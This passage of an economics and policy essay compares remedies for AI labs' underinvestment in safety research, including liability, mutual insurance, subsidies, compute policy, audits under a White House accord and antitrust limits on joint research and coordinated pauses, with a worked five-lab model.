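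These benefits don't require many labs. If each rival independently finds 60% of serious flaws, two would together catch 84% and nine would catch nearly all. Labs that use the same tests will miss the same flaws, so later checks would add even less than in this example. Government institutes and universities can also do some of the checking if the labs give them enough access.

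## Which remedies correct which failure

Economists studied a similar pair of failures in pollution long before AI labs existed. Companies invest too little in clean technology, such as a better filter for factory waste, because polluters do not pay for the harm they do and rivals can copy the invention. Jaffe and colleagues argue that governments need both policies that charge for pollution or limit it and policies that support research directly.

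Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004), in *Technology Policy for Energy and the Environment*, expect a charge or limit on pollution to matter most, because it also creates customers for pollution filters. A factory that pays nothing for polluting has little reason to buy a filter, even an excellent one developed with public money. They trace this idea to the economist John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that a rise in the price of an input leads people to invent ways of using less of it. But they think there would be too little research even with the right charge, because others can copy the results. They especially doubt that markets would develop the technology to deal with a climate catastrophe, because the returns to such research are so uncertain.

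Carolyn Fischer and Richard Newell estimated the cost of relying on one policy in "Environmental and Technology Policies for Climate Mitigation" (2008). They simulated the US electricity industry under six policies, each strong enough to achieve the same cut in carbon emissions. A price on emissions was the cheapest and a research subsidy the most expensive. A research subsidy gives power companies no reason to burn less coal in the plants they already have, so the whole cut has to come from making renewable energy cheaper. A combination of policies cost significantly less than any single policy.

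### Five labs under each remedy

The worked model of five labs gives a similar ranking. The table assumes own-accident loss and the same made-up inputs as before, and its last column counts each expected catastrophe as a $100 trillion loss.

| Remedy | Knowledge at each lab | Research spending, all labs | Expected catastrophes | Research plus expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | $19 billion | 0.025 | $2.5 trillion |
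| Labs decide on research jointly | 3.40 | $28 billion | 0.0083 | $862 billion |
| Labs merge into one | 3.91 | $20 billion | 0.001 | $120 billion |
| Each lab pays for all the harm it causes | 6.91 | $58 billion | 0.00025 | $83 billion |
| Joint research and full liability | 8.01 | $67 billion | 0.00008 | $75 billion |

Full liability alone brings the total cost to within about 10% of the lowest possible. Joint research alone leaves it at more than eleven times the lowest, because the labs still ignore 99% of the damage. Once labs are liable for all the damage, doing the research jointly saves another $7.5 billion. That would be a good reason to do it, but it is far less than the $1.7 trillion that joint research saves as the only remedy.

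A merger gives the combined lab $5 trillion to lose and removes four sources of accidents, but the lab would still invest 3.00 units less in alignment than the 6.91 that would be best for society with a single lab. Five separate labs that paid for all their harm would together be four times safer than this unregulated monopoly. The model leaves out what customers would lose from higher prices and less variety.

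A research subsidy can in principle correct both failures in research. If the government pays a share s of the cost, a lab stops at

K = ln(ℓ·h0/((1 − s)c)).

To reach 8.01, the subsidy s would have to be 299/300, with the government paying about $66.5 billion and each lab about $44 million. At that rate, a lab that passed off a $1 billion capability project as safety research would pay only about $3 million, so auditing would be difficult. If labs already paid for all the harm they caused, a subsidy of two-thirds would be enough.

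Even the larger subsidy would give a lab no new reason to take precautions, such as testing a model for longer or delaying its release, and the race for first place would be as intense as before.

### Liability and its ceiling

Courts could not impose the full liability in the table, because limited liability caps a lab's losses at what it owns, and the labs' $1 trillion stakes already include all of that. Courts can make a lab expect to lose what it has. In the model, a lab that expects to lose only a tenth of its value after a catastrophe does no safety research. If a change in the law convinced it that it would lose everything, it would do 2.30 units, but courts could not raise that to 6.91.

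To get around the ceiling, Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages (money beyond the victims' losses) after smaller accidents that could easily have been disasters, while the company can still pay. Suppose labs would have 1,000 such accidents for every $100 trillion catastrophe. Adding about $100 billion in damages for each accident would make labs account for the whole loss. If there were only 50 accidents per catastrophe, the damages for each would have to be about $2 trillion, more than the lab is worth. The proposal also depends on the small accidents and the catastrophe having the same causes, since otherwise labs would learn to prevent only the small ones.

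A fee charged in advance would avoid the ceiling. If a lab had to pay $100 trillion multiplied by its hazard, it would keep buying knowledge until its hazard was one in 20,000. The fee would then be $5 billion, which a trillion-dollar company can afford. But to set the fee, a regulator would have to distinguish a hazard of one in 20,000 from one in 10,000, and nobody can do this for an AI system.

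Weil's argument also assumes that liability leads companies to look for safer methods. The best evidence comes from medical devices, where Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have found effects in both directions. In "Tort Reform and Innovation" (2017), they studied American states that limited how much injured patients could recover from doctors and hospitals. Inventors then patented fewer medical devices, mainly in those states. Doctors with less to fear from lawsuits were probably less eager to buy devices that make treatment safer.

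In late 2009, the public learned that a Los Angeles hospital had given 206 patients about eight times the intended dose of radiation during brain scans. "Risk-Mitigating Technologies" (2021), by Galasso and Luo, compares later patents and product approvals for radiation devices with those for other devices. It finds that makers of radiation equipment developed more ways to reduce the dose and brought out more new products. Lawsuits followed the accidents, but the study measures the effect of public alarm, and demand from hospitals for safer scanners may have mattered more than the courts. AI labs can expect less of this pressure to prevent rare catastrophes.

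The opposite happened with medical implants. Around 1990, thousands of patients sued over faulty jaw and breast implants. Vitek, which made the jaw implants, went bankrupt, so its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each one. DuPont won nearly all of the cases, but it and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In "When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?" (2022), Galasso and Luo found that implant patents fell by roughly a third compared with patents for other medical devices. The suppliers' own patents on polymers such as Teflon did not change significantly.

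The difference seems to be who faced the risk. A scanner company could design a safer scanner and sell it. DuPont earned almost nothing from implants and did not design them, so it made sense for it to leave the market. The same could happen in AI if a small developer caused a disaster and went bankrupt. Victims might then sue the company that rented it chips, and chip owners might refuse to deal with small developers. That would stop some dangerous work, but also some safety research.

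### An insurer that the labs own

Compulsory insurance makes a lab pay now for part of a possible future loss. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives the most detailed proposal for frontier AI. Trout would require cover for catastrophes but not for routine accidents, and favours a single specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). Under the proposal, a lab could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, because it would then be insuring itself.

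Such a mutual could address both failures. It could charge a careless lab more, inspect its work or refuse to cover it, which would give the lab a reason to take precautions. A better safety method would also reduce the mutual's claims whichever customer used it, so the mutual would have a reason to fund safety research, as car insurers jointly do. An insurer with competitors would have less reason to fund such research alone, because its rivals' claims would fall too.

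How much this helps depends on how much money backs the policy. Suppose the five labs in the worked model decided together on research and agreed that each would contribute $100 billion after an accident at any other. They would count $1.4 trillion per accident and choose 3.74 units of knowledge, compared with 3.40 for joint research alone. If they pledged everything they owned, they would choose 5.01, still well below 8.01.

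Insurance can also make labs less careful, because others pay for their accidents. If five members shared a $20 billion claim equally, the lab at fault would pay only $4 billion. The mutual would have to watch its members closely to offset this. Trout asks when insurers monitor well enough to leave the public safer, and acknowledges cases where they did not, including insurers that set premiums too low in order to win customers and some that encouraged box-ticking.

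Premiums could also help when a lab's leaders underestimate the danger, because an insurer that took the danger seriously would still charge for it. But the insurer would need a credible way to estimate the risk, which is much harder for AI than for cars.

### Paying for the research

Public research funding directly addresses the knowledge spillover, because the government benefits from a method whichever lab uses it. But in the worked model, the effect depends on how the government pays. If it funds research elsewhere and gives the results to the labs, the first 2.30 units only replace research the labs would have done themselves. That would cost the public $11.5 billion and save the labs $19 billion without changing the hazard. Each further unit would make every lab safer. A subsidy that covers part of the labs' own research costs avoids this problem because it gives them a reason to do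 more.

Real grants probably replace less private work than this, because they can fund exploratory research that no lab would have paid for. But a lab with little to lose from a catastrophe may still not use the results.

Governments can also help with computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model labs that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Safety takes more work as performance improves:

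safety = A·(safety compute)^α / performance^θ.

Performance grows as the compute a lab devotes to it raised to the power β. Here β measures returns to compute, not the spillover rate. For identical labs, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both one half and θ is 1.5. If a lab doubles its compute for both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 16%, so a 10% risk becomes about 11.7%. With the same α and β but θ below 1, cheaper compute would make the lab safer.

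A small subsidy for just one lab can increase the danger by intensifying the race, but a very large one can bring the danger close to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured lab can concentrate on safety. Jensen and colleagues also find that helping a lab that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually reduces the risk, while helping one that is only somewhat more careful often increases it. So a government that wants to back the responsible lab would have to be confident that the difference is large.

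General compute subsidies are still not a good remedy for spillovers, because labs can also use them for capability research. Compute reserved for safety research would be closer to the research subsidy in the worked model, but both require deciding what counts as safety research.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes funding alignment research with a fee on labs. A regulator would arrange deals in which two labs share compute, data or discoveries. Since these deals would speed up AI, the regulator would charge the labs a fee equal to the added expected harm. Labs would join voluntarily, and one that raced alone would pay nothing, so the fee would tax certain kinds of cooperation but not most racing.

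Kapelko starts from Tan's race, in which players may deploy a system even though they expect doing so to leave them worse off. Better alignment research shrinks the range of prizes for which this happens. Kapelko proves that a steady flow of deals eventually eliminates this range, but progress is slow. If safety research starts from a low base, doubling the number of deals shortens the wait by a factor of only about 1.4.

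The size of the fee looks like a serious difficulty. By Kapelko's formulas, two labs gain from a deal only if their combined value is greater than

2λe^(−λτ)D/μ,

where λ is the rate of safety learning, τ the time spent on safety research before release, μ the growth rate of the labs' value and D the loss in a catastrophe. Take two labs worth $1 trillion each, with λ at 10% a year, τ at two years and μ at 30% a year. A deal that raised their combined value by 5% would be worth $100 billion to them. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the fee would be about $273 billion and they would not sign. That is the right outcome for a deal so dangerous, but the research fund would get nothing. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the fee would be $27 billion, and the labs would be tempted to hire lawyers and arrange the deal themselves. Kapelko expects the threat of exclusion from later deals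 to prevent this.

The fund also has to pay for research that makes AI safer without making it more capable. Kapelko shows that if too much of the work speeds up capabilities, the fund never catches up, however many deals it taxes. This condition would be hard to meet. RLHF, for example, was developed partly as safety research but also made models more useful.

### Audits that leave speed alone

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence focuses on precautions. (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the "super intelligence" in its name refers to AI in general.) Gan describes four layers that each company sets up: internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results.

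An audit does not by itself make a lab bear more of the harm it causes. It could do so indirectly if insurers used the results to set premiums or courts treated a failed audit as evidence of negligence. But under the accord, companies can keep the results private and face no penalties, though its text says it may make sense to put the steps into law over time.

The companies' regular meetings on safety standards could spread knowledge between them, but nobody would pay a company for what it contributed. If the meetings raised the spillover rate in the worked model from one half to one, each lab under own-accident loss would cut its research budget from $3.8 billion to $2.3 billion and be exactly as safe as before. Under shared loss, the same change would raise knowledge at each lab from 3.40 to 3.91.

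Gan's model of racing labs suggests what additional safety work could achieve if nothing restricts the labs' speed. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would also speed up by moving more compute from customers to capability research, raising the share for that research from 50% to 75%. If they kept to their old speed, the probability would fall to about 46%, by interpolation from Gan's other results. With the same 25% safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4%.

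Gan does not model inspection, so these results don't show whether the audits would work. A good audit might stop one reckless release, which would be worth a lot. In the model, though, most of the danger remains even after a very large increase in safety research, as long as labs are free to race.

### What antitrust law allows

Joint research and a joint slowdown both require competitors to cooperate, but antitrust law treats them differently. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without considering their benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

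Antitrust law usually judges joint research on safety methods under its more lenient standard, the rule of reason. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that standard for qualifying joint research, and companies that notify the government of their venture can't be made to pay triple damages if they lose a lawsuit. But according to Just Security, labs often work together too quickly and informally for the notification process. Labs can also ask the Department of Justice or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an opinion on a plan, but getting one often takes months.

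A pause is harder. Felstead goes through four versions of a scheme by Alaga and Schuett, in which labs stop work on a type of model after one of them fails a test for dangerous abilities:

- A lab that pauses on its own, with no agreement, runs little legal risk.
- Labs that sign a contract to pause together run a considerable one, because a court could see it as a plain restriction of output.
- If each lab signs separately with the same outside auditor, the arrangement may still work like an agreement between them, though they would have a better argument for the rule of reason.
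- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

A safety motive would not guarantee that an agreement among labs to slow down is legal under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the claim that competition itself was the danger. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. Felstead notes that courts sometimes hesitate to condemn an unfamiliar kind of agreement outright, so they might at least consider the benefits of a slowdown. Even if federal enforcers approved, state attorneys general and private companies could still sue.

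Companies now have less official guidance on cooperating with competitors. In December 2024, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on the subject. They said the guidelines used outdated methods and failed to address technologies such as AI, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. In February 2026, the agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

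The argument became public in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development and said the government would have to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. He thought they wanted protection from new competitors. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for a waiver. The same month, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to write an exemption into law.

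Some of this disagreement comes from people talking about different kinds of cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes current and former antitrust officials who think existing law has room for safety work. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any lab with a concern, and pointed to a 2014 statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to cause antitrust problems. That is reassuring for a lab that wants to warn its rivals about a vulnerability, but Mondaq cautions that the statement does not necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases, which Amodei's slowdown would need.

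Two articles in Lawfare propose ways to clarify antitrust law. One suggests that Congress create safe harbours for safety cooperation, or that the antitrust agencies promise in new guidance to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The other focuses on coordinated pauses, where it finds the legal problem most serious. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities needs special protection.

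Pooling safety research would reduce the knowledge spillover failure, and for now American labs can pool much of it with modest legal risk. Antitrust law gives them far less room to agree to slow down. A government could still impose a common limit on speed without an antitrust exemption, because the labs would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement.
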